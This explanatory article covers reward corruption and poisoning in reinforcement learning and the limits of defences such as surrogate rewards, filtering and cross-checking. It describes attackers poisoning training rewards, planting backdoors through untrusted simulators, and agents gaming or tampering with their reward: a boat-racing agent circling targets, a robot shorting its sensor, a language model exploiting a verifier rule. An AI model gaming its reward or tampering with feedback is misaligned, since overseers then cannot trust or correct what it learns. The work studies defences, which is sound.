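# Recovering clean rewards from corrupted ones in reinforcement learning, and where this defence fails

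## How rewards get corrupted and where a defence can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave from numerical rewards. Over many trials, it comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. Engineers use it to control robots, rank recommendations and tune language models. The rewards define the task, so anything that distorts them before they reach the agent can change what it learns.

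The true reward is the number by which people judge the agent's behaviour. The observed reward is the number the training process receives, which a sensor, a human grader or an attacker may have altered. Reward recovery is a defence that estimates the true reward from observed rewards and trains the agent on the estimates. How well it can work depends on how the rewards were corrupted.

### A robot with two rooms

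Suppose a robot cleans a hall and a kitchen. Its state is the room it is in, and its actions are to sweep or to move to the other room. Sweeping earns a reward of 1 in the hall and 2 in the kitchen, which is dirtier, and moving earns 0. The rooms get dirty again at once, so this is a continuing task, meaning one that never ends. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. This setup is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance.

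The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, the sum $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts in the hall and sweeps there forever earns 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If it moves to the kitchen, it earns nothing on the first step and 2 on every later one, for a return of $0.9 \times 2/(1-0.9) = 18$. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return from every state, is to go to the kitchen and stay there.

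Now suppose the dirt sensor in the hall shows 3 whenever the true reward is 1. Staying in the hall appears to be worth 30, so an agent that learns from its observations without error will stay there and earn a true return of 10. Its regret, the reward lost compared with a stated better policy (here the optimal one), is 8.

Q-learning, the algorithm behind much of the theory of reward corruption, finds a policy without knowing any of these numbers in advance. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

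$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r$ is the observed reward. The agent usually takes the action with the largest entry, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps trying everything. The maximum on the right carries an error in $r$ from the kitchen's entries into the hall's entry for moving to the kitchen. In a larger building, the error would spread to the entries for other rooms too.

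### Faults, graders and attackers

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) points out that physical conditions such as temperature and lighting affect a robot's sensors. Sensor errors that average to zero mostly slow learning down, because they cancel out over repeated updates. A sensor that always reads high in bright rooms is worse, because more data only brings the agent's estimate closer to the wrong value.

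Human graders produce both sorts of error. They may give the same behaviour very different marks, and some of the differences are systematic. A grader who likes long answers will overrate them, and an agent trained on those marks will learn to write at length, though nobody intended it. These errors matter more as people supply more of the rewards. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, mention the large volumes of human-labelled rewards that developers collect to tune language models.

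In reward poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters rewards during training to change the policy that the agent learns, often towards a particular target policy. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical chatbot that learns from the sentiment of its users' replies. When the chatbot compliments a hostile user, the user answers angrily instead of thanking it as an ordinary user would, and the system turns the anger into a negative reward. The attacker does this without touching the software. Other attackers have more direct access. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a developer who trains an agent on an untrusted simulator, where someone can tamper with the reward channel and perhaps plant a backdoor.

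*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists rewards as one of five targets for attack, along with the environment, observations, actions and policies. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who can change either the rewards or the way the environment responds to actions, and who wants to avoid detection. The timing of an attack also matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate adversarial noise with small changes to video game frames that mislead an agent after its training is over. Reward recovery can't help against this test-time attack, because the attack changes what the agent observes and leaves its policy intact.

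### Four models of corruption

Researchers must specify what the corruption can do before they can prove anything about a defence. Four models of corruption are common, and they differ in other ways besides how severe the corruption is.

The mildest kind of corruption is random error at fixed rates. If the reward can take only two values, two numbers describe the noise: $e_+$, the probability that the agent observes the low value when the true one is high, and $e_-$, the probability of the opposite mistake. With more values, the rates form a confusion matrix, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability of observing value $k$ when the true value is $j$. Wang and colleagues mostly assume these rates are the same in every state. Fixed rates can still do harm. If the robot's sensor misreads a true 2 as a 0 six times in ten, the observed reward for sweeping the kitchen averages 0.8 per step, less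 than the hall's 1, so the robot settles in the hall. An attacker could also cause such errors by rigging a sensor to reverse its readings in a fixed pattern.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a much stronger attacker. Training consists of $K$ episodes, which are separate runs with a beginning and an end, and the attacker may corrupt at most $\varepsilon K$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate. At any step of those episodes, the attacker can see the state, the action and the genuine outcome, then replace the reward with any real number and the next state with any state.

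Having 10 per cent of rewards wrong is very different from having 10 per cent of episodes corrupted. If each reward has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong and an episode lasts 100 steps, fewer than three episodes in 100,000 will contain no wrong rewards, so a guarantee that allows for 10 per cent of episodes being corrupted does not cover this noise. Conversely, a method built for fixed error rates has no protection against a single episode with rewards in the millions.

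The third model lets the attacker change the reward at every step but limits the size of each change. In the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks, the agent receives $r_t + \delta_t$ in place of $r_t$, with $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$ for every step $t$. Every attack on a Q-learner fails if $\Delta$ is small enough, and some attack is guaranteed to succeed if it is large enough. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also measure the total change, summing the absolute changes over all steps and episodes. This measure suits an attacker who can make large changes but only a few of them.

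In the last model, the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the goal. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who knows the true reward function $\overline{R}$ and replaces it with the nearest function $\widehat{R}$, by Euclidean distance, under which the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by a chosen margin. The size of the change has no fixed limit, but minimizing it leaves a pattern that a defender can use.

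Suppose an attacker wants the robot to sweep whichever room it starts in and never move, and wants to change the rewards as little as possible. Raising the hall's reward from 1 to just over 1.8 would work, because staying there would then be worth slightly more than 18. Spreading the change across several rewards reduces the distance from the true rewards from 0.8 to about 0.59. With the hall at about 1.44, the kitchen at about 1.60 and the move out of the hall at about −0.04, staying and leaving are both worth roughly 14.4, and a slight further change makes staying better. No single change exceeds 0.45, so the third model with $\Delta = 0.45$ would also allow this attack. Banihashem and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state, which guarantees that the attacker's problem has a solution. That assumption doesn't hold for the robot, so this calculation compares returns from the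 hall directly.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on poisoning use "adaptive" for two different abilities, and a defence that withstands one may fall to the other.

An attack can adapt to the learner. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues calls an attack non-adaptive if it computes its change to the reward from only the state, the action and the next state, and adaptive if it also uses what the agent has learned so far, such as its current Q-table. An adaptive attacker could watch the robot's Q-table and change the reward only when the entry for moving to the kitchen is about to exceed the entry for staying.

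An attack can also adapt to the defence if the attacker knows which correction or filter the defender runs. The attacker then shapes the corruption to get past it, and could prepare everything before training starts.

The attacker in the 2021 paper, who corrupts a fraction of episodes, has both abilities, since it fully knows the learning algorithm and sees the whole history of interactions. The 2020 attacker reads the Q-table, but the learner it attacks has no defence. The thrifty attacker has neither ability. It computes its attack once, assuming that the agent will simply maximise the poisoned rewards, and doesn't change it afterwards.

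### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some distortions are harmless because they don't change which policy is best. Multiplying all the robot's rewards by a positive number $k$ changes the two returns from the hall to $10k$ and $18k$. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises each policy's return by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10c$ here. The kitchen still has the higher return in both cases. So in a continuing task, a defender only needs to recover the true reward up to a positive scale and a constant.

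Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose sweeping the kitchen now finishes the job, gives a single reward of 12 and ends the episode. Moving there and finishing is worth $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, which beats the 10 for sweeping the hall for ever. If we add 1 to every reward, the hall is worth 20 and finishing is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 13 = 12.7$, so the robot will never finish. Subtracting a constant can have the opposite effect. If the final reward is 10, the robot should stay in the hall (10 against 9), but taking 0.5 off every reward makes finishing the better choice, at 8.05 against 5. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still leaves the best choice unchanged in both versions.

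De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, explain the asymmetry by treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent waits forever and earns zero. The constant is not added to those waiting steps, so a policy that ends the episode early collects less of it. Adding the missing amount to the last reward restores the original ranking of policies. In the example, the final reward must rise by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ instead of 1. Finishing is then worth 20.8 against 20, which restores the original gap of 0.8. This correction is an instance of potential-based shaping, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They proved that if any function assigns each state a number, called its potential, then adding the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of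 the old one to each reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also found that other changes, apart from positive scaling, may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and errors are random, the average observed reward equals $e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)$ times the true one, so the noise scales the reward and adds a constant. As long as $e_+ + e_-$ stays below 1, such noise cannot change the best policy in a continuing task, however much it slows learning, but it can in a maze that ends at the exit. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, with $e_+ = 0.2$, $e_- = 0.3$ and a discount factor of 0.9. Leaving now appears to be worth 0.8, while wandering forever appears to be worth $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$, so the agent learns to avoid the exit. Chen and colleagues cite a positive scaling plus a constant as corruption that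 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that claim needs qualifying for tasks like the maze.

### Three places to act

Every defence needs some assumptions about the corruption, because without any, no method can guarantee a good policy. The three main families of defence differ in which assumptions they need.

Reward recovery replaces each observed reward with an estimate of the true one and then trains the agent as usual. This requires either knowing how true rewards turn into observed ones or being able to learn it from regularities in the data, such as the same action in the same state always earning the same true reward.

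Reward filtering removes or down-weights data whose rewards look corrupted, without estimating the correct rewards. It requires a rough idea of how clean data vary, and the corrupted share must be small enough that the clean data determine what looks normal. Filtering can't detect the thrifty attack on the robot, because every record of sweeping the hall shows the same reward of 1.44 and none stands out.

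A robust-policy method treats the true reward as uncertain and picks a policy that does well under every plausible candidate. Banihashem and colleagues infer the plausible candidates from the poisoned rewards by assuming that the attacker made the smallest change needed and that the attacker's margin is below a known limit.

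## Why true rewards cannot be recovered without assumptions

That every defence needs assumptions is a theorem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved it for a model they call the corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, and a true reward function $\overline{R}$ gives each state a number between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C$ takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward:

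$$\widehat{R}(s) = C(s, \overline{R}(s))$$

Rewards belong to states here and not to actions, which costs little generality, since a state can include the action that led to it.

One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In the model, $C$ turns any true reward in the shower into 1 and leaves rewards in the other rooms unchanged. Another example comes from a real experiment in 2016, when Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat racing game and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over while losing every race. No attacker was involved, because the agent's designers had themselves written a scoring rule that rewarded something they didn't want.

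### The theorem and its proof

Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its worst-case regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's in the world where that shortfall is largest. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function remains possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

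The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If the original world has true rewards $\overline{R}(s)$ and corruption $C$, the mirror world has true rewards $1 - \overline{R}(s)$ and a corruption function $C^-(s,x) = C(s, 1-x)$, which turns the reward back over before corrupting it. The observed rewards are then identical:

$$C^-(s,\, 1-\overline{R}(s)) = C(s, \overline{R}(s))$$

An agent can only react to what it observes, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns a total true reward of $g$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it earns $t - g$ in the mirror world.

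Let $M$ be the most that any policy could earn in the original world and $m$ the least. The best policy in the mirror world then earns $t - m$. The agent's regret is $M - g$ in the original world and $(t-m)-(t-g) = g - m$ in the mirror world. Whatever the agent does, these add up to $M - m$, the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem.

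More data can't help the agent tell the two worlds apart, because they always produce the same data. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true rewards.

### A consistent lie about ten actions

A small amount of corruption can make true rewards impossible to recover. In an invented example, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Action 1 has a true reward of 1, and the other nine have a true reward of 0. An attacker always reports a reward of 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2.

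| Action | True reward if the attacker is at work | True reward if nobody interferes | Observed reward in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent tries every action a thousand times, action 2 shows a reward of 1 every time and the others always show 0. A method that infers noise from disagreement between repeated observations therefore estimates an error rate of zero and leaves the rewards unchanged. The agent then settles on action 2 and loses 1 at every step.

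Knowing the overall error rates would barely help. Every true 1 shows up as 0, and one in nine true 0s shows up as 1. A defender who knew both rates could work out that action 2's reward is fake, but would still have to guess which of the nine actions showing 0 has the true reward of 1.

If the designers can rule nothing out, the theorem's factor of a half understates the agent's worst-case loss in this example. Whatever rewards the agent observes, it takes at least one of the ten actions no more than a tenth of the time on average. If only that action earns a true reward, the agent loses at least 0.9 per step. Choosing at random among all ten actions guarantees a loss of no more than 0.9, so no strategy has a better worst case than random choice.

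Experiments with language models suggest that the consistency of reward errors matters in practice too. Developers often train these models with a verifier, a program that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword, and notes that a model can learn to trigger such errors but not random ones. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the verifier accepted wrong answers that set off a rule tied to the word "python". Training collapsed when the rule fired every time. At 80 per cent, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50 per cent the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. The ten-action case is harsher because the attacker also hides the good action. In this experiment,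 the verifier still rewarded correct answers, so they received more reward on average than wrong ones once the rule fired only half the time.

### Assuming that few states are corrupt

The obvious fix is to assume that most rewards are uncorrupted. Everitt and colleagues let the designers name some states as safe and assume that at most $q$ of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and good rewards are common. At least half the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least nine in ten have a true reward of 0.1 or more, and so on. This rules out the ten-action case, where nine of the ten actions give no reward.

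Ordinary agents can still do about as badly as possible. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and two of these rewards may be corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the state with the observed reward of 1.0. But the true reward there may be 0.1, while the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent then loses 0.9 at every step, and with $n$ risky states the loss is $1 - 1/n$.

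Everitt and colleagues proved that a Bayesian agent has the same worst-case regret, even though it uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Such an agent starts with a probability for every combination of true rewards and corruption, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the true reward it expects. Once it has visited every state, it learns nothing from further visits, so it settles on whichever state its starting probabilities favour. The same observations also fit a world where that state is a poor one. A Bayesian agent can still do well on average if its starting probabilities are well chosen, but choosing them means making assumptions about the true rewards and the corruption.

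Everitt and colleagues also considered limiting how far each observed reward can differ from the true one, but decided against it because their own examples break any useful limit. In the shower example, the observed reward is the maximum, while the true reward may be zero. Such a limit is better suited to modelling an attacker who can change rewards only by a limited amount than a broken sensor.

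### Cross-checking reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward observed in the shower is too high, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state receives a report about the reward of another, randomly chosen state. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, and that at most $q$ states corrupt the reports received there.

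Under these assumptions, the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state that the designers know to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward, because at most $q$ reports are wrong and the correct ones, which number more than $q$, all agree.

Suppose the cleaning robot's building also has a study, and at most one room garbles reports. The robot receives reports that sweeping the kitchen has a reward of 2 when it is in the hall and the study, but a report of 0 when it is in the kitchen. It can conclude that the true reward is 2. With only the hall and the kitchen, it would have one report for each value and couldn't tell which was true. If two rooms might garble reports, it would need five rooms, so that three correct reports would outnumber two false ones.

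Sometimes fewer reports are enough. In an example from the paper, there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the agent is told in both that the reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. These must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only while in that state, so it sees 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. It can rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

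Cross-checking would also defeat the attacker in the ten-action case if each action led to a separate place with reports about all ten actions, and the attacker controlled two of those places. Eight accurate reports would outvote two false ones. But if the attacker could change the reports about action 1 in every place, all ten would agree on the same false reward. The number of reports matters less than whether their errors have a common cause. For example, ten graders who all overrate long answers would not correct one another's error. Everitt and colleagues think their assumption is natural for sensor faults but suggest that a supervisor's misjudgements need a different analysis.

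A single trustworthy report can be enough to recover the true rewards if the corruption follows a known rule. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, uses a game with two buttons, only one of which pays, and a scorekeeper who reports the results. After four rounds the reports may flip, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started reversing every result. Both explanations predict the same reports from then on, so more reports cannot distinguish them. One independent record of what a later round paid shows which explanation is right, because a scorekeeper who starts lying in this game never stops. In practice such checks cost money, so a defender has to ration them.

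A model that has the evidence may still use it badly. Nik Khah gave such records to Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, and asked whether the scorekeeper was honest. The model identified every dishonest scorekeeper, but it called an honest one dishonest 38 per cent of the time even when nothing had changed. It had to answer with one letter, without writing out its reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do much better.

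Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a practical training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem to justify restricting the corruption, and assume that tampering adds the same amount to every rating the agent could receive in a given state. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. If the performed action inflates the rating, the inflated rating applies to the other action, which was drawn independently. The inflation therefore cancels out over many steps, and training doesn't favour tampering.

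They tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and the distance between two movable blocks stores its feedback. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. The best decoupled agent tampered in 6 per cent and earned 13.7. An agent trained on the true rewards earned 14.8 and also disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes. A similar agent without decoupling, which asked for ratings of the actions it actually performed, tampered in 18 per cent of episodes, so most of the improvement came from using ratings that already account for an action's long-term effects. Those ratings came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, which a real defender wouldn't have.

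### Smooth rewards and honest majorities

Other assumptions need no extra reporters. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually from state to state, while corrupt rewards differ sharply from those of nearby states. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of any two states may differ by no more than that distance. The algorithm scores each state by how badly its observed reward violates this limit, marks the states with the worst scores as corrupt, and stops when the remaining states satisfy the limit. It then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward that the limit allows, given the rewards of the clean states.

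The test was a small grid in which the true reward rises by 1 with each step towards a goal worth 10. Two corners have an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. A clean cell next to one of them has a reward of 7, so the corner's true reward must be between 6 and 8, and the algorithm uses 6. A standard agent headed for a corner and earned a true total of 48. With the correction it earned 64, the best possible, though it needed 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards.

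The method is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, though the agent also reached 64 in a second grid that breaks this condition. The distance itself is the harder requirement, because the designer must know in advance how quickly true rewards can change. An attacker who gradually raised the rewards across a whole neighbourhood would leave no spike to detect. In the ten-action case, no two actions are closer together than any other two, so the method cannot tell which rewards are corrupt.

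*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) notes that a simple median recovers the true reward if the clean rewards never vary and most observations of every action in every state are clean. A clean majority across all observations is not enough. If the agent tries all ten actions equally often, the attacker in the ten-action case corrupts only a fifth of the observations, but that fifth includes every observation of actions 1 and 2, so the median for each is the false reward.

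### Settling for good enough

Designers who can't get extra reports can use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as an alternative to always taking the best-looking option. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the top tenth of options drawn from some trusted source, such as the actions a human might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is at most ten times that of choosing from the source directly.

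Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. If at most $q$ of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense described above, setting $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}$ keeps the long-run regret per step to at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2$$

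With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06. In the earlier example, ten states show rewards of 0.1 to 1.0, and the best-looking state has a true reward of 0.1. With $q = 2$ the threshold is about 0.55, so the agent picks among the five states showing 0.6 or more. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.62. The regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for an agent that chooses the best-looking state.

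The agent never learns the true rewards, and it gives up some reward even if nothing is corrupt. It also depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones. In the ten-action case, any threshold above zero leaves only the fake. Everitt and colleagues found the same dependence in a grid experiment with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and some goal tiles with a reward of 0.9. With four goals, a quantiliser with $\delta = 0.8$ averaged a true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning. With one goal it averaged only 0.05, although lowering $\delta$ to 0.2 raised this to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because an unlucky draw can leave the agent on the corrupt tile.

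Choosing the threshold is risky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the equivalent setting in Taylor's version as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, but also raises the risk of a failure that may be sudden.

### Random errors with a fixed pattern

Wang and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict the theorem, because they study random errors that follow a confusion matrix, usually the same one in every state. This assumption rules out the lie about the ten actions. If a true 0 always has the same chance of showing up as 1, an attacker can't inflate action 2 and leave actions 3 to 10 alone. If the defender also knows the matrix and can invert it, they can correct for the remaining errors with a surrogate reward that equals the true reward on average.

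Recovery depends more on the corruption being the same across states than on its being random. Suppose the attacker in the ten-action case lies only nine times in ten. The observed rewards for actions 1 and 2 now vary, so a method can detect noise. But if it treats the most common reading for each action as the true reward, it will estimate that rewards of 1 are misread a tenth of the time and rewards of 0 about a hundredth of the time. Correcting for such small errors still leaves action 2 with the highest estimated reward.

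Even when the error pattern is fixed, a defender who has to estimate the matrix needs a further assumption. Wang and colleagues' procedure starts by assuming no noise, then treats the most common observed reward for each action in each state as the true one and counts the departures from it. A sensor that reverses every reading has the same error pattern in every state and produces the mirror world of the theorem's proof, and the procedure would treat its reversed readings as true. The procedure would also fail on a sensor that misreads the kitchen's 2 as a 0 six times in ten, because 0 would be the most common reading.

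Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires true rewards that do not vary. Suppose the robot's sensor shows 2 in the kitchen 52 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. The true reward there may always be 2, with a sensor that often fails. A robot in the hall should then go to the kitchen, for a return of 18 against 10 for staying. Or the sensor may be perfect and the kitchen dirty only 52 per cent of the time, in which case going there is worth about 9.4 and the robot should stay in the hall. No number of observations can distinguish these two cases, so they estimate the matrix only for tasks in which the same action in the same state always earns the same true reward.

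## Undoing random reward errors with a confusion matrix

If reward errors follow a fixed, known pattern, a defender can cancel them on average without identifying which rewards were wrong. Wang and colleagues (posted 2018, published 2020) replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, whose average over the noise equals the true reward. They adapted the idea from classification, where a program learns to label examples from training data that contains some wrong labels. As *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) explains, Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to adjust the penalty for each mistake so that, on average, training on noisy labels matches training on correct ones. Most corrections of this kind require the error rates, which are rarely available in practice.

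### Solving for the surrogate reward

Suppose the true reward is either a high value $r_+$ or a low value $r_-$. As before, $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the probabilities of misreading a high reward and a low one. The agent can't tell which observations are wrong, so the defender has only two numbers to choose: $\hat r_+$, which replaces every observed high value, and $\hat r_-$, which replaces every observed low one. They give the right averages if

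$$(1-e_+)\,\hat r_+ + e_+\,\hat r_- = r_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_-\,\hat r_+ + (1-e_-)\,\hat r_- = r_-$$

The equation on the left covers steps with a high true reward, and the one on the right covers steps with a low one. Solving the pair gives

$$\hat r_+ = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat r_- = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0, and a sensor misreads a 1 as a 0 in 20 per cent of cases and a 0 as a 1 in 10 per cent. The denominator is $1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$, so an observed 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 = 9/7$ and an observed 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 = -1/7$. A true 1 then gives an average surrogate reward of $0.8 \times 9/7 - 0.2 \times 1/7 = 1$, and a true 0 gives $0.1 \times 9/7 - 0.9 \times 1/7 = 0$. The agent receives either 9/7 or −1/7 at every step, so the surrogate rewards match the true ones only on average.

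With $M$ possible values there are $M$ equations, one for each true value. If $\mathbf{R}$ lists the reward values, $\hat{\mathbf{R}}$ lists their surrogates and $\mathbf{C}$ is the confusion matrix, the equations are $\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{C}\,\hat{\mathbf{R}}$, so

$$\hat{\mathbf{R}} = \mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{R}$$

The cleaning robot has rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and one of its faulty sensors misreads a true 2 as a 0 six times in ten. Its matrix and surrogates are

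$$\mathbf{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{R}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An observed 2 counts as 5, to make up for the times the sensor missed a 2. Sweeping the kitchen averages $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ again instead of 0.8, so the robot goes back to preferring it.

For rewards that can take any value in a range, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a single value. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but make the matrix larger, so it takes more data to estimate.

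### Convergence and its price

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal Q-table with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the defender knows $\mathbf{C}$ and that $\mathbf{C}$ is invertible. The learning rates must also sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as they do if the agent uses a rate of $1/n$ for its $n$th update of an entry. The rates are then large enough in total to correct any starting value, but shrink fast enough for the noise to average out.

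The proof is short because the standard convergence proof for Q-learning already allows random rewards, as long as they have the right average and bounded variance. Surrogate rewards meet both conditions. Wang and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

The price is extra variance. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they showed that

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \le \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) \le \frac{M^2}{\det(\mathbf{C})^2}\,R_{\max}^2$$

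where $\det(\mathbf{C})$ is the determinant of the matrix. For two values the determinant is $1-e_+-e_-$, or 0.7 in the worked example. The upper limit there is about 8.2, which is very loose: the actual variance is about 0.33 when the true reward is 1 and 0.18 when it is 0. Both are roughly twice the variance of the uncorrected observations.

More variance means that the agent needs more data. Wang and colleagues analysed a version of Q-learning that works in $T$ phases and can ask a simulator for a sample of any action in any state. To come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal return from every state, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at most on the order of

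$$\frac{1}{\det(\mathbf{C})^2}\cdot\frac{N\,\log(N/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, where $N$ is the number of states times the number of actions times $T$. Noise enters through the factor $1/\det(\mathbf{C})^2$. The square appears because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so rewards that scatter ten times as widely need a hundred times as many. A determinant of 0.7 roughly doubles the bound, and a determinant of 0.1 multiplies it by 100.

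This is only an upper limit, so it leaves open whether a cleverer method could do better. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) gives a lower limit on regret for bandits, simpler tasks with a single state where the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions. The limit applies to any algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem. As two-value noise gets heavy, it also grows with $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, so these algorithms can't do much better in bandits. The paper's own algorithms match the lower limit.

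Their application is one of the few where the defender knows the confusion matrix. To protect their privacy, users of a recommendation system randomly reverse some of their answers at rates set in advance. If a quarter of all answers are reversed, its determinant is 0.5 and the regret bound is four times what it would be with honest answers.

When there are many reward values, the determinant can greatly exaggerate how much more data is needed. Suppose there are 17 values and, 30 per cent of the time, the sensor swaps the lowest with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. The determinant is $0.4^8$, or about 0.0007, and the bound rises by a factor of more than two million. But each swapped pair behaves like a two-value reward with a determinant of 0.4, for which about six times as much data should be enough.

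### When the error rates approach a sum of 1

If a true 1 is misread half the time and a true 0 is misread 40 per cent of the time, the denominator is only 0.1. The surrogate reward is then 6 for an observed 1 and −4 for an observed 0. These surrogates still average to the true reward, but the agent has to detect a difference of 1 between good and bad actions from rewards that vary by 10. If the second error rate rises to 49 per cent, the surrogates become 51 and −49.

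When $e_+ + e_- = 1$, the formula divides by zero. No other formula would help, because the observed rewards contain no information about the true reward. The agent observes a 1 with probability $1-e_+$ when the true reward is 1 and with probability $e_-$ when it is 0, and here $1-e_+ = e_-$.

Past that point, the observed rewards become informative again. A sensor that misreads 80 per cent of 1s and 90 per cent of 0s has a determinant of −0.7, and the formula turns an observed 1 into −1/7 and an observed 0 into 9/7. This sensor is as useful as the one in the worked example if the defender knows it is usually wrong.

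### With two reward values, the correction only rescales and shifts

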